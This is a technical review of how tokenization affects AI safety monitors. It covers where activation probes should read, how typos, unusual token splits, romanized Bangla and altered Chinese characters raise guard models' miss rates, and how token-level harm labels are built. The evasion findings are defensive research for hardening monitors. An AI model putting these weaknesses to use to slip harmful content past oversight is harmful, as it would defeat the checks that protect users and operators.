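Models can handle unusual splits because their early layers rebuild whole words from the pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split English words that normally form a single token. At each layer, they checked whether the last piece's hidden state was closer to the original word's input vector than to any other in the vocabulary. In the 32-layer Llama 2 model, this was true for most words in the middle layers, with a peak of more than 80% at layer 15. It was true in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words.

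Words that always take several tokens have no input vector of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently. They inserted the hidden state of a word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. The model could not repeat 22.6% of the words from any layer's hidden state. Rare names and technical terms usually take several tokens, and a safety monitor may need to recognize them.

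Models can also rebuild words from text split into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a text's canonical tokens they could recover from the hidden states. At the best layer, the share ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%, depending on the model and the benchmark. To test whether the models use these rebuilt words, they removed the corresponding component from the hidden states. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began in early layers but barely changed when it began in late ones. They also blocked attention, which moves information between positions, between the characters of a word, and this too did the most harm in early layers.

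The share of tokens a model recovers is a poor measure of robustness across model families. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% of the tokens but lost 35.8 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8% and lost only 2.3 points. Within one family, though, stronger recovery in the early layers was associated with smaller losses.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Llama 2 rebuilds two-piece words mostly at layer 1, counting from zero. Attention carries information from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, combines the two. Words with more pieces take more layers. Two-piece words are mostly rebuilt by layer 2, and six-piece words by layer 6. They found the same two steps in twelve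 models. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention the relative distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while those with an older encoding of absolute positions needed five to ten.

Reconstruction can fail even for a common word. After `ad|vanced`, Llama 2 predicts nearly the same continuations as after the whole word "advanced". After `advance|d`, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" had started a new word. To measure reconstruction, Busigin and Pinter took hidden states near the end of the network and compared that of the last piece with that of the intact word. The most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the 20% of split words with the closest match, and 24% of the time in the 20% with the poorest match.

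A linear classifier on an early layer told these two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. It would presumably do worse across all words, because the test left out the middle 60%. An operator could still run such a classifier beside a safety probe, to warn when the model has failed to assemble a word that the probe's score depends on.

### Where a probe should read

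These findings suggest that a probe should read at the last piece of a word or later, and above the first five to ten layers, depending on the model. None of the reconstruction studies tested a safety probe, however. A hidden state depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so in the model's reply about flour on the `low|est` shelf, no layer at "low" can contain the word "lowest". At "est", the first layers are still combining the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues could also tell real words from invented ones with 89% accuracy at the last piece, but only 61% at the piece before it. A streaming monitor can apply this with little delay by waiting for the next word to begin before it gives weight to a score.

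There is also some reason to avoid the end of the network. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) retokenized programming prompts at different points in OLMo-2-7B's pretraining and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved from its position under the canonical tokenization. The average displacement shrank during training in every layer they plotted except the final one, where it grew. Ghosh and Jyothi's retrieval test matched sentences to their translations by the last token's final hidden state, and retokenization reduced accuracy in all three models.

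The final layer in the OLMo measurements differs from the one before it only by a rescaling of the hidden state, so the size of the displacement can depend on whether one measures it before or after rescaling. Many probes normalize their inputs, and these might gain less from the earlier layers than one would expect from the raw distances. An early-to-middle layer is a reasonable first choice, but the evidence for a particular layer is weaker than the evidence for reading after the word is complete.

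Ordinary typos near the position a safety probe reads can make it miss more malicious prompts. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to detect such prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the user's message. Adding about three common typing errors per message, most of them near the end, lowered the detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

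The cause was mostly local. A typo rotated the hidden state at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect had dropped below 15% of that. David and colleagues therefore appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, hidden from the user, and retrained the probe to read at the end of that text. The detection rate with typos was then 98.7%. Probes that combined all positions lost at most half a point, but when every second word contained a typo, a probe that averaged over all positions lost 16.8 points.

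Typos change the text as well as the tokens, and the detection rates don't separate the two effects. The angles come from typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so they measure the effect of swapping a token, not of moving a boundary. But since models seem to process retokenized words much like misspelled ones, a probe that reads right after an oddly split word may well have the same problem.

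### Does harm pass because the model copes better than the monitor?

Robust models might seem to be good news for safety, but they can also make a weak monitor more dangerous. The argument for this asymmetry has four premises:

1. A harmful message reaches the monitored model as an unusual token sequence.
2. The model recovers the meaning well enough to act on it.
3. The monitor does not, and its score stays below the threshold.
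4. The model does not refuse the request on its own.

If all four hold for the same message, the harmful content gets through. If the model also failed to recover the meaning, it would matter less that the monitor missed it.

The serving software largely determines how often unusual token sequences arise by accident. There is good evidence that models recover the meaning of these sequences, at least for English and for strong instruction-tuned models. The evidence is weaker for many other languages and for OLMo-2-7B, which kept only 73.1% of its performance. The benchmarks measure correct answers to harmless questions, and complying with a harmful request may require less understanding, or more.

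The premise that the monitor fails has much less support. It does not hold for a guard model that receives plain text, because the retokenized sequence never reaches it. A guard model that did receive the unusual tokens could rebuild words by the same means as any other language model, though a small one might do so less well. Yang and colleagues found that splitting text into single characters lowered ARC-Easy scores by 24.5 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 points for the one with 3 billion and 2.3 points for the one with 7 billion. A small guard that monitors a large model, a common choice to save money, might therefore miss a message that the large model handles well. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that deliberately chosen segmentations can raise the miss rates of guard models.

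The typo experiment provides the closest evidence for activation probes. A separate language model compared the replies to clean and misspelled prompts and judged that the monitored models had understood the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. The probe's detection rate fell by 12 points. If both rates applied to the same harmful messages, misunderstanding could explain at most 5.4 of those points, so at least 6.6% of the messages would be understood but newly missed. David and colleagues measured the two rates on different messages, so this calculation is only illustrative. For a model that misunderstands 27% of retokenized messages, the same 12% of extra misses could all fall on messages it misunderstands, so average scores alone can't establish whether the probe misses messages the model understands.

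Typos changed the model's decision to refuse or comply in 27 of 294 pairs of harmful prompts, making it more cautious in 12 and less cautious in 15. The asymmetry is therefore plausible for probes that read a single position and possible for small guards. Establishing it would require a retokenization experiment that records both the model's reply and the monitor's verdict on the same harmful messages.

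### Training on several segmentations

Developers can reduce the sensitivity by training a model on several token sequences for the same text. Kudo proposed this for translation in 2018. BPE-dropout, a later variant for BPE, skips some merges at random. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites gains of up to 2.5 points on a set of multilingual tasks for two BERT-type models, a type that developers often use as classifiers.

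Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the method with identical text. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". Each of the 10,000 training questions appeared in ten random tokenizations. The table shows the results for one of their sampling methods, which gives equal probability to all token sequences with the same number of extra splits.

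| Extra splits in training, relative to canonical tokens | Accuracy, canonical test | Change with random retokenization |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| 10% | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| 50% | 96.2% | −0.6 points |
| 100% | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

Training on varied sequences almost eliminated the loss, without reducing canonical accuracy or slowing the model at run time. The gain in the last row probably reflects the task, because shorter tokens reveal the letters, which helps the model count or compare them but should do little for a judgment about harm. Training also made the model's hidden states more similar when the same word was split in different ways, so a probe on such a model might receive more consistent input.

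Putting varied tokenizations in the prompt, or using them only in pretraining, helped less than fine-tuning on them. Steger and colleagues gave a larger Llama model ten solved examples in unusual tokenizations in the prompt, without changing its weights. Accuracy on retokenized letter questions rose from 70.3% to about 81%, but the gains on general benchmarks were mostly small. Using varied tokenizations only in pretraining gave a very small model mild protection, and fine-tuning on them added much more.

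The remedy was less effective in the multilingual experiment. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all their languages. Training on 30 copies of each question with varied tokenizations raised accuracy on retokenized questions from 71.8% to 74.8%. But training on 30 identical canonical copies raised it to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from repetition. The relative loss from retokenization was 8.5% before training, 8.6% after training on the varied copies, and 9.4% after training on the identical ones. The varied copies kept the model from becoming more sensitive to retokenization but did not make it less sensitive. The training set was small and entirely in English, and the questions required knowledge as well as reading. Any of these could explain the difference from the letter task.

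A developer could train a guard model the same way, by including each labelled message in several tokenizations. A guard's tokenizer normally produces canonical tokens, so any benefit would have to come from messages it splits badly, such as those with rare words or spelling mistakes. With a probe, developers usually keep the monitored model fixed and train only the small classifier. David and colleagues tried an equivalent method, retraining their single-position probe on messages with random typing errors. Its detection rate on misspelled messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%. This recovered about 70% of the loss, but the rate was still almost five points below that of the probe that read after the appended text.

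## Labelled spans: evidence from entity recognition and harm annotation

A monitor that redacts personal data, or stops a reply at the first harmful word, has to locate the relevant text as well as classify it correctly. Researchers have worked on this problem longest in named entity recognition, the task of finding names such as those of people, places and companies. Annotators label words, but most current models make predictions for pieces of words, so developers need a rule for transferring labels between words and pieces.

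The usual scheme tags the first word of an entity B (begin), any further words of it I (inside) and all other words O (outside). In "Marie Curie visited Brussels", the tags are B, I, O and B. If a tokenizer splits "Curie" into `Cur|ie`, a developer has three options:

- Label the first piece. Only "Cur" carries the word's tag, and training and scoring ignore "ie".
- Label all pieces. Both "Cur" and "ie" get the tag I, and the model has to predict both correctly.
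- Pool the pieces. The developer combines the hidden states of "Cur" and "ie", for example by averaging them, and the model makes one prediction for the word.

### From characters to tokens and back

Character positions are a convenient way to store a span because they don't depend on a tokenizer. In the sentence "Rent was 9,323.0 in May.", the amount occupies characters 10 to 16. Loukas, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2022), in *FiNER*, use this number to show how finely BERT's tokenizer splits figures. It becomes five pieces:

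| Piece | Characters | All pieces labelled | First piece labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 6–8 | O | O |
| 9 | 10 | B | B |
| , | 11 | I | ignored |
| 323 | 12–14 | I | ignored |
| . | 15 | I | ignored |
| 0 | 16 | I | ignored |
| in | 18–19 | O | O |

To convert the predictions back to a character span, a program joins the neighbouring B and I pieces and takes the positions of the first and last characters, which gives 10 to 16 again. With first-piece labels, it extends the tag from "9" to the end of the word and gets the same result.

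Off-by-one errors arise when two programs count differently. The positions above start at 1 and include the last character. Many programming tools start at 0 and record the position just after the end, so they store the same span as 9 to 16. If such a tool receives the numbers 10 and 16, it selects ",323.0", and a redaction would leave the 9 visible. In training data, the same error can remove the label from the whole amount if the developer labels only first pieces, because the "9" now lies outside the span.

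Sometimes no conversion rule can recover the span. Suppose an annotator marks the year in "FY2026", characters 3 to 6, and the tokenizer splits the text into `FY20|26`, so that the first token straddles the edge of the span. Labelling every token that overlaps the span gives characters 1 to 6, while labelling only the tokens wholly inside it gives 5 to 6, which is half of the year's digits. A model that predicted every token label perfectly would still fail on this span under exact scoring. For redaction, the overlap rule is safer, since removing two extra letters usually does less harm than leaving two digits in place.

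### Pooling across languages and tasks

The choice among the three options matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) compared nine ways of combining a word's pieces into one representation, in nine languages and with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the hidden states of the sixth of twelve layers, so the set-up closely resembles an activation probe for single words. The table shows some of their accuracies with mBERT. In the "attention" method, a small network learns how much weight to give each piece.

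| Task | First piece | Last piece | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0% | 90.7% | 88.1% | 93.9% |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Korean entities | 92.8% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| Finnish entities | 95.3% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| English entities | 91.0% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 90.8% |

Finnish marks case at the end of the noun, so a classifier that reads only the first piece mostly misses it. In entity recognition, the gap between the best and worst methods was only 0.4 to 1.8 points, depending on the language and the model, and the first piece was one of the better choices. Some differences were statistically significant, though often not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The accuracies include words outside any entity, so they may understate the effect on entities.

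The good results for the first piece don't carry over to most activation probes. BERT-type models read text in both directions, so the hidden state at "Cur" can contain information from "ie". Labelling the first piece is therefore reasonable for a guard model built on a BERT-type classifier, but not for a probe on a model that reads only from left to right. Ács and colleagues found that the last piece's advantage was largest in the lower layers, where using the last piece was up to eight times as accurate as using the first on Finnish case. This fits the evidence that models assemble words in their early layers.

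Their data also show that token labels transfer poorly between models. The two tokenizers treated only 58 of 2,800 test words in the grammar tasks identically, and 51 of those were words that neither split. Labels stored by token number therefore fit only one vocabulary, whereas labels stored by character position can be converted for any vocabulary.

### Numbers and drug names

Fragmentation does more harm when the labelled words are also the ones that split most. Loukas and colleagues collected 1.1 million sentences from about 10,000 company reports, in which auditors had tagged figures with accounting categories such as lease expenses. The dataset covers the 139 most frequent categories, and about 91% of the tagged spans are numbers. The average span is 1.04 words long but splits into 2.53 BERT pieces.

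A predicted span counts as correct only if its boundaries and category are both exactly right. A model that labels every piece of "9,323.0" must get five labels right. If each label has an independent 98% chance of being right, the model gets the whole amount right about 90% of the time.

A BiLSTM, an older type of neural network, reached an F1 of 77.3 on whole words and 71.3 on pieces of words. BERT reached only 75.1 on pieces, despite extensive pretraining. Loukas and colleagues then added a layer that selects the most plausible sequence of labels as a whole. This raised the piece-based BiLSTM to 76.2 and BERT to 78.0, but lowered the word-based BiLSTM to 69.4. They suggest that the layer prevents nonsensical sequences, such as the beginning of one category followed by the inside of another. A word-based model rarely produces these, so the layer has little to correct.

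They also tried to avoid the fragmentation itself, using a version of BERT that they had pretrained on financial filings. These are its macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Treatment of numbers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Split, all pieces labelled | 72.6 ± 0.4 |
| Split, first piece labelled | 77.1 ± 1.7 |
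| One token for all numbers | 78.9 ± 1.3 |
| One token for each pattern of digits and punctuation | 80.1 ± 0.2 |

First-piece labelling keeps the same split and changes only the number of predictions per word, yet it recovers 4.5 of the 6.3 points between the plain model and the one with a single number token. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the extra predictions. The remaining difference, between 77.1 with first-piece labelling and 78.9 with the number token, is small compared with the variation between runs, and the models with number tokens also saw those tokens in pretraining. The plain model's score may be slightly too high, because the overall F1 printed next to it matches the development set instead of the test set.

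Drug names show a similar pattern. *An Information Extraction Study* (Theodoropoulos and Moens, 2023) examined medical texts that mention drugs and their side effects. BERT's tokenizer split each word in a drug name into 3.9 pieces on average, compared with 2.1 for a word outside any entity. It split the three words of "sodium polystyrene sulfonate" into nine pieces. Pooling the pieces into words raised the entity F1 of three models by 0.7 to 0.9 points, for example from 89.2 to 89.9. The gains are about as large as the variation across the ten test splits, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, but all three models improved.

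The scores in these studies are out of date because much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested. The arithmetic still applies to any system that makes a separate prediction for each piece and needs all of them to be right. A monitor for dangerous chemistry or risky medical advice must also handle the kind of technical word that tokenizers split most.

### How safety datasets get their token labels

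Annotators can usually agree on where a drug name starts and ends. Most harmful-content datasets, however, have only one label for each response, so developers who want token labels have to derive them. As a harmless stand-in, suppose a policy forbids telling anyone where the flour is, and a model replies, "Flour keeps well. It sits on the lowest shelf." The reply clearly breaks the policy, but it is less clear which tokens should be labelled as the violation.

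Li and colleagues use grammar to decide which words count as harmful in their dataset, FineHarm. A language model first divides each response into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless. They keep a response already labelled harmful only if it has at least one harmful sentence, and a benign one only if it has none. A part-of-speech tagger then picks out the content words in the harmful sentences, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and all of these count as harmful. In the example, they are "sits", "lowest" and "shelf".

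The published counts suggest that the language model labelled too many sentences as harmful. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 benign responses and ended with 16,245. If the consistency check accounts for the whole reduction, the model labelled at least one sentence as harmful in 45% of the responses already labelled benign. This may be because its instructions were to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive". The check removes such errors from the benign responses, but it can't detect when a merely sensitive sentence in a harmful response is labelled harmful, because that response passes if any of its sentences has a harmful label.

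The grammatical step narrows the labels only a little. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words are labelled harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, roughly seven in ten of their words are labelled harmful. In a sentence about breaking into someone's email account, "email" and "account" would both count as harmful.

Li and colleagues rejected two alternatives to the grammatical method. One marked the tokens to which an uncensored model and a safety-trained model assigned very different probabilities. The other asked a language model to make a response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. They inspected the results by hand and found neither method reasonable. They also trained a monitor on each set of labels, and the grammatical method gave the best macro-F1, 97.9 against 89.9 and 92.8. That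 score measures verdicts on whole responses, so it shows that the labels are useful for training but is weak evidence that they mark the right words.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a method for finding the token at which a response becomes unsafe. For every token in an unsafe response, several language models continue the text from that point, and a guard model judges each completed response. A token passes the first check if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial, a threshold the developers chose because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot. Some models might write something harmful after almost any opening, so another language model must also judge the text up to that token as unsafe, without guessing what follows. The first token that passes both checks marks the onset, and every token from there on gets the response's label.

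Because the method takes the first token that passes, random variation tends to place the onset too early. Suppose the developers sample ten continuations per token, so that at least nine have to be unsafe, and that the true share of unsafe continuations is 80%, just below the threshold. Each token has a 38% chance of passing the first check, and the chance that at least one of five in a row passes is 91%. More finely split text has more tokens at which this can happen. The second check should catch many of these cases, though perhaps not those where the text is close to the threshold. Tokens that end in the middle of a word pose another problem. After "It sits on the low", the models may continue with "lowest" or "lower", or treat "low" as complete, and models with other vocabularies have to split the unfinished text in their own way.

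*SingProbe Technical Report* introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark for streaming monitors that marks the onset of harm at the start of a sentence. The responses come from existing datasets, and three language models must first agree on each response's label. A model then rereads the response as sentences are added one at a time, and the onset is the start of the sentence at which it first judges the text unsafe. The developers checked the 210 samples of the core version by hand, while the full version, with 2,428 samples, relies on the models. They also put harmless background text or disclaimers before some of the harmful passages, because harm in existing datasets usually begins near the start and a monitor could score well just by reacting early.

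The training data for *SentGuard* likewise consist of 62,000 full and partial conversations, with the partial ones cut off at successive sentence ends. The cuts are more frequent around the first unsafe sentence, where examples are most useful for training, and texts that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe are labelled "uncertain".

The three methods for marking tokens label the second sentence of the flour reply differently. A label of 1 means harmful. The Qwen3Guard column assumes that both checks first succeed at "est".

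| Token | FineHarm | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingStreamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| est | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| . | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A monitor that had learned one of these conventions perfectly would agree with another on only three to five of the eight tokens.

### How label errors limit a score

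A test can't show a monitor to be more accurate than its labels allow. Let a be the share of tokens that a monitor judges correctly and e the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term covers the tokens where the monitor and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect monitor scores 90%, and a monitor with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%.

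AUROC has a similar limit. Let α be the share of harmless tokens among those labelled harmful, and β the share of harmful tokens among those labelled harmless. A monitor that separates the two groups perfectly then gets an AUROC of

1 − (α + β)/2.

With α = 10% and β = 2%, the best possible result is 0.94.

The limit applies only to monitors that don't share the labels' errors. Li and colleagues labelled FineHarm's training and test sets with the same procedure, so a monitor trained on FineHarm can learn to flag nouns and verbs in sensitive sentences. That monitor could score close to 100% on tokens, higher than one that located harm correctly. The Sing Team inspected FineHarm by hand and reported "substantial noise" in its labels, without giving a rate. In the team's comparison, the token-level AUROCs of nine monitors span about one point on FineHarm and nine points on SingStreamBench. A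 limit set by FineHarm's labels could explain the narrower range, although SingStreamBench also contains texts designed to be harder.

A harmful response in FineHarm has about 21 sentences of 20 words each, so an annotator who places the onset one sentence too early or too late mislabels about 5% of the words. The error matters more for measurements of delay, because a monitor that triggered at exactly the right word would appear about 20 words late or early.

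Human labels don't remove the problem. In one sentence in the financial data, auditors tagged the lower end of a range of lease terms but not the upper end. For its test of detection delay, the Qwen3Guard team found so little agreement about individual tokens that it asked annotators to mark only the first unsafe sentence. The team then dropped the samples on which annotators disagreed and kept 1,382. This made the labels more reliable but removed the responses in which harm emerges so gradually that people disagree about where it starts.

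### What carries over to harmful content

Personal data, passwords and slurs resemble the entities in these studies, and monitors that look for them face the same problems. These items are short and have clear edges, so missing one token can spoil a redaction. Labelling every token separately creates more chances for error, and converting between characters and tokens needs the same care.

A drug name in the medical data has 1.4 words on average, whereas a harmful response in FineHarm has about ten sentences labelled harmful. One mislabelled piece hardly matters in a passage of 200 words. The Sing Team also argue that harm often lies in how words combine and in their context, so there may be no harmful word to find. In the flour reply, "lowest" and "shelf" are harmless words, and the sentence breaks the policy only because "it" refers to the flour. Better pooling within a word can't supply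 that connection, so the small gains in entity recognition are a poor guide to what it would do for such content.

Studies that ask annotators to mark harmful tokens tend to cover the easier cases. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses chosen because their unsafe spans were easy to locate. Two monitors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the one Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, tended to trigger before the marked onset. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to overfitting on keywords. The training labels could also have contributed, since the Qwen3Guard method can place onsets too early, and FineHarm marks content words from the start of a sentence even if the harmful part comes at its end. Responses whose unsafe spans lack a clear boundary have no agreed onset against which to measure either monitor.

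For most harmful content, the sentence is therefore the smallest unit that current labels support well. A developer can still train a monitor that scores every token, but should test its timing against the starts of sentences and treat finer differences with caution. Some text is hard to divide into sentences, including code, lists and languages that don't mark the end of a sentence with punctuation.

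Pooling may be more useful for combining scores than for locating harm. If a monitor first reduced the token scores within each word to one score, a word split into four tokens would count once. A window or a required number of flags would then cover the same number of words however finely the tokenizer split them. Pooling would not improve the quality of the scores, and it would need a separate word splitter for Chinese, Japanese and other languages written without spaces.

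## Paired moderation tests across scripts and character forms

A paired moderation test gives a monitor the same message in several written forms, all with the same label, and compares the verdicts. Many people write one language in several forms. A speaker of Bangla (Bengali), for example, may use the Bengali script in a letter, Latin letters in a chat, and a mixture of Bangla and English among friends. Unlike most of the retokenization experiments, paired tests have covered guard models directly. However, they isolate causes less precisely, because changing the characters alters more than the token boundaries.

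### One Bangla request in three forms

In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and sorted them into four levels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. They kept each prompt in its native script and added a romanized version, which a translation model wrote in Latin letters, and a code-mixed version, in which a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The test set has 2,049 prompts, 698 of them safe. Six general language models, instructed to act as classifiers, and three guard models judged every prompt in all three forms.

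| System | Misses, native | Misses, code-mixed | Misses, romanized | False alarms, native | False alarms, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, mean | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |

Code-mixing raised miss rates only slightly, and by about the same amount whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu, which use three different scripts. Mixed-script text is therefore not a serious problem in itself for these systems. Romanization raised miss rates much more on average, but the models differed widely. The miss rate rose from 47.4% to 49.1% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and from 49.2% to 87.8% for Cohere's Command A+.

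Llama Guard 3 detected more unsafe prompts in romanized text than in native script (48.2% versus 42.7%), but it also flagged harmless prompts about twenty times as often. IndicGuard flagged fewer unsafe and harmless prompts when they were romanized, so a lower threshold for romanized text might recover some of the missed detections. PolyGuard detected fewer unsafe prompts and flagged more harmless ones, which a shift in its scores alone can't explain.

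The false-alarm rates come from a narrow sample. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints that a template turned into customer requests. A service with more varied harmless traffic could have quite different rates.

### Whether the harmful replies get through

Kabir and colleagues provide some of the evidence missing from the earlier discussion of whether harm can get past a monitor because the model handles unusual input better than the monitor does. However, they changed the script and not just the tokens. They had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts, and other models judged whether each reply complied with the request. The table shows how many harmful or severe prompts received a compliant reply, first without a guard and then with PolyGuard blocking every prompt it flagged.

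| Model | No guard, native | No guard, romanized | PolyGuard, native | PolyGuard, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 20.3% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 18.9% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 11.5% |

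Romanization let more harm through for the first four models, because the guard missed more prompts and the models complied more often. TigerLLM and Command A+ complied less, apparently because they no longer understood the requests. They also failed on the merely offensive prompts, which call for a helpful answer. Command A+ responded appropriately to 71.0% of these in native script and 25.2% in Latin letters.

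The asymmetry therefore appears with models that read romanized Bangla well. The exact percentages are uncertain because the two judging models agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether a reply complied, and a third model decided the rest.

### Altered Chinese characters

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a rarer change than everyday romanization, in which a writer replaces Chinese characters with forms that look similar. They used 980 short texts from three datasets of harmful Chinese content and two kinds of alteration, one that stays within Chinese writing and one that also borrows from other scripts. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context named the original in 99.1% of cases, so the meaning should have remained clear to human readers.

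Annotators marked the words in each text on which its label depends, such as an insult and its target. Wang and colleagues then altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both. Twelve general language models judged the original and altered versions, some of which were also presented as images. This produced 176,916 pairs of verdicts.

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy | Correct verdicts kept |
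|---|---|---|
| Label-critical words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Rest of the text | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| All pairs | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

Overall, the miss rate rose by 6.1 points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Changing the critical words did more harm than changing the rest of the text, and almost all of this gap remained after adjusting for the share of characters altered. But false alarms rose nearly as much when only the rest of the text changed (4.8 points) as when only the critical words did (5.1). Unusual writing around a harmless statement was enough to make some models classify it as harmful.

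The alteration changed many verdicts, although average accuracy fell by only 5 points. The models classified about 50% of the original texts correctly, and 24.3% of those correct verdicts became wrong, which lowered accuracy by 12 points. About 7% of all pairs went from wrong to right, which offset much of that loss. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run on the unaltered text would reveal. The starting accuracy was low partly because the labels were disputed. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.33 before they reconciled their judgments, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

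The differences between models were larger than any of these averages. On a smaller set of 157 texts, with both parts altered by the cross-script method, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5% of its correct verdicts and Intern-S1-Pro kept 43.3%. All twelve models gave one verdict per text. A token monitor that relies on high scores at a few critical words might lose more, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

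### How much of the damage is due to tokens

Changing the script of a text changes the tokens a monitor receives, but the new form was usually also rare in the monitor's training data. In an overview of safety datasets, Kabir and colleagues list no romanized Bangla for either PolyGuard or IndicGuard. To see how much such examples matter, they trained the same small classifier on one written form at a time. The table shows the classifier's macro-F1 over the four safety levels.

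| Test form | Trained on native | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The tokenizer and the pretraining are the same in every column. A classifier trained on native script loses 47.8 points when the test switches to Latin letters. Training on romanized prompts recovers 40.8 of those points, even though the tokenizer splits the text the same way, so most of the loss comes from a lack of romanized training examples. The remaining 7 points could come from awkward token boundaries, less pretraining on romanized text, or ambiguity in the text itself, since romanized Bangla merges several vowels and consonants that the native script distinguishes.

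A higher token count probably doesn't explain why romanization nearly doubles PolyGuard's miss rate, either. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen3 splits Bengali script almost character by character. If the Qwen model behind PolyGuard does the same, a native-script word in the test set takes about five or six tokens. The romanized words are only slightly longer in characters, and Latin-script tokens usually cover several characters each, so romanization would reduce the number of tokens per word. This is an estimate, because Kabir and colleagues report no token counts.

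The altered Chinese characters provide better evidence that the form of the input matters. Wang and colleagues asked each model to copy the text as it appeared, restore the intended message and then give a verdict. They recorded the first step that went wrong. With their main settings for how closely a copy or restored message had to match, 24.8% of the altered inputs led to a reading error, 12.0% to a recovery error and 32.8% to a judgment error. These shares depend heavily on the settings. The share of reading errors, for example, ranged from 16.7% to 33.8%.

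Combining these shares with the overall accuracy gives more stable figures, which vary by less than two points across the settings. The models judged about 48% of cases correctly when they had read and restored the text correctly, and about 40% when they had not. Since accuracy on unaltered text was about 50%, most of the judgment errors would probably have occurred without the alterations. Failures to read or restore the text may explain roughly half of the lost accuracy, unless those texts were also harder to judge.

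Wang and colleagues also showed the models the altered texts as images, which bypass the text tokenizer. On the smaller set, with typed input, the models kept 83.6% of their correct verdicts after alterations within Chinese writing and 76.2% after cross-script ones. With images, the cross-script figure was the higher one, at 80.7% compared with 78.1%. The shapes were the same in both conditions, so the cross-script forms seem to be harder because of how the models receive them as text. Only ten of the twelve models accepted images, so the comparison is slightly uneven. It also doesn't separate the effect of a badly placed token boundary from the effect of a token that was rare in the model's training data.

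An operator who finds a gap in moderation results between two scripts should check the training data first. Tokenization is a more likely cause when the characters are unusual.

### Training on every written form

The classifier trained on all three forms of Bangla has 237 million parameters, far fewer than any of the guards in the test. It missed 0.7% of unsafe native-script prompts, 1.0% of code-mixed ones and 0.4% of romanized ones. The guards missed 30% to 63%, so the classifier appears to solve the problem.

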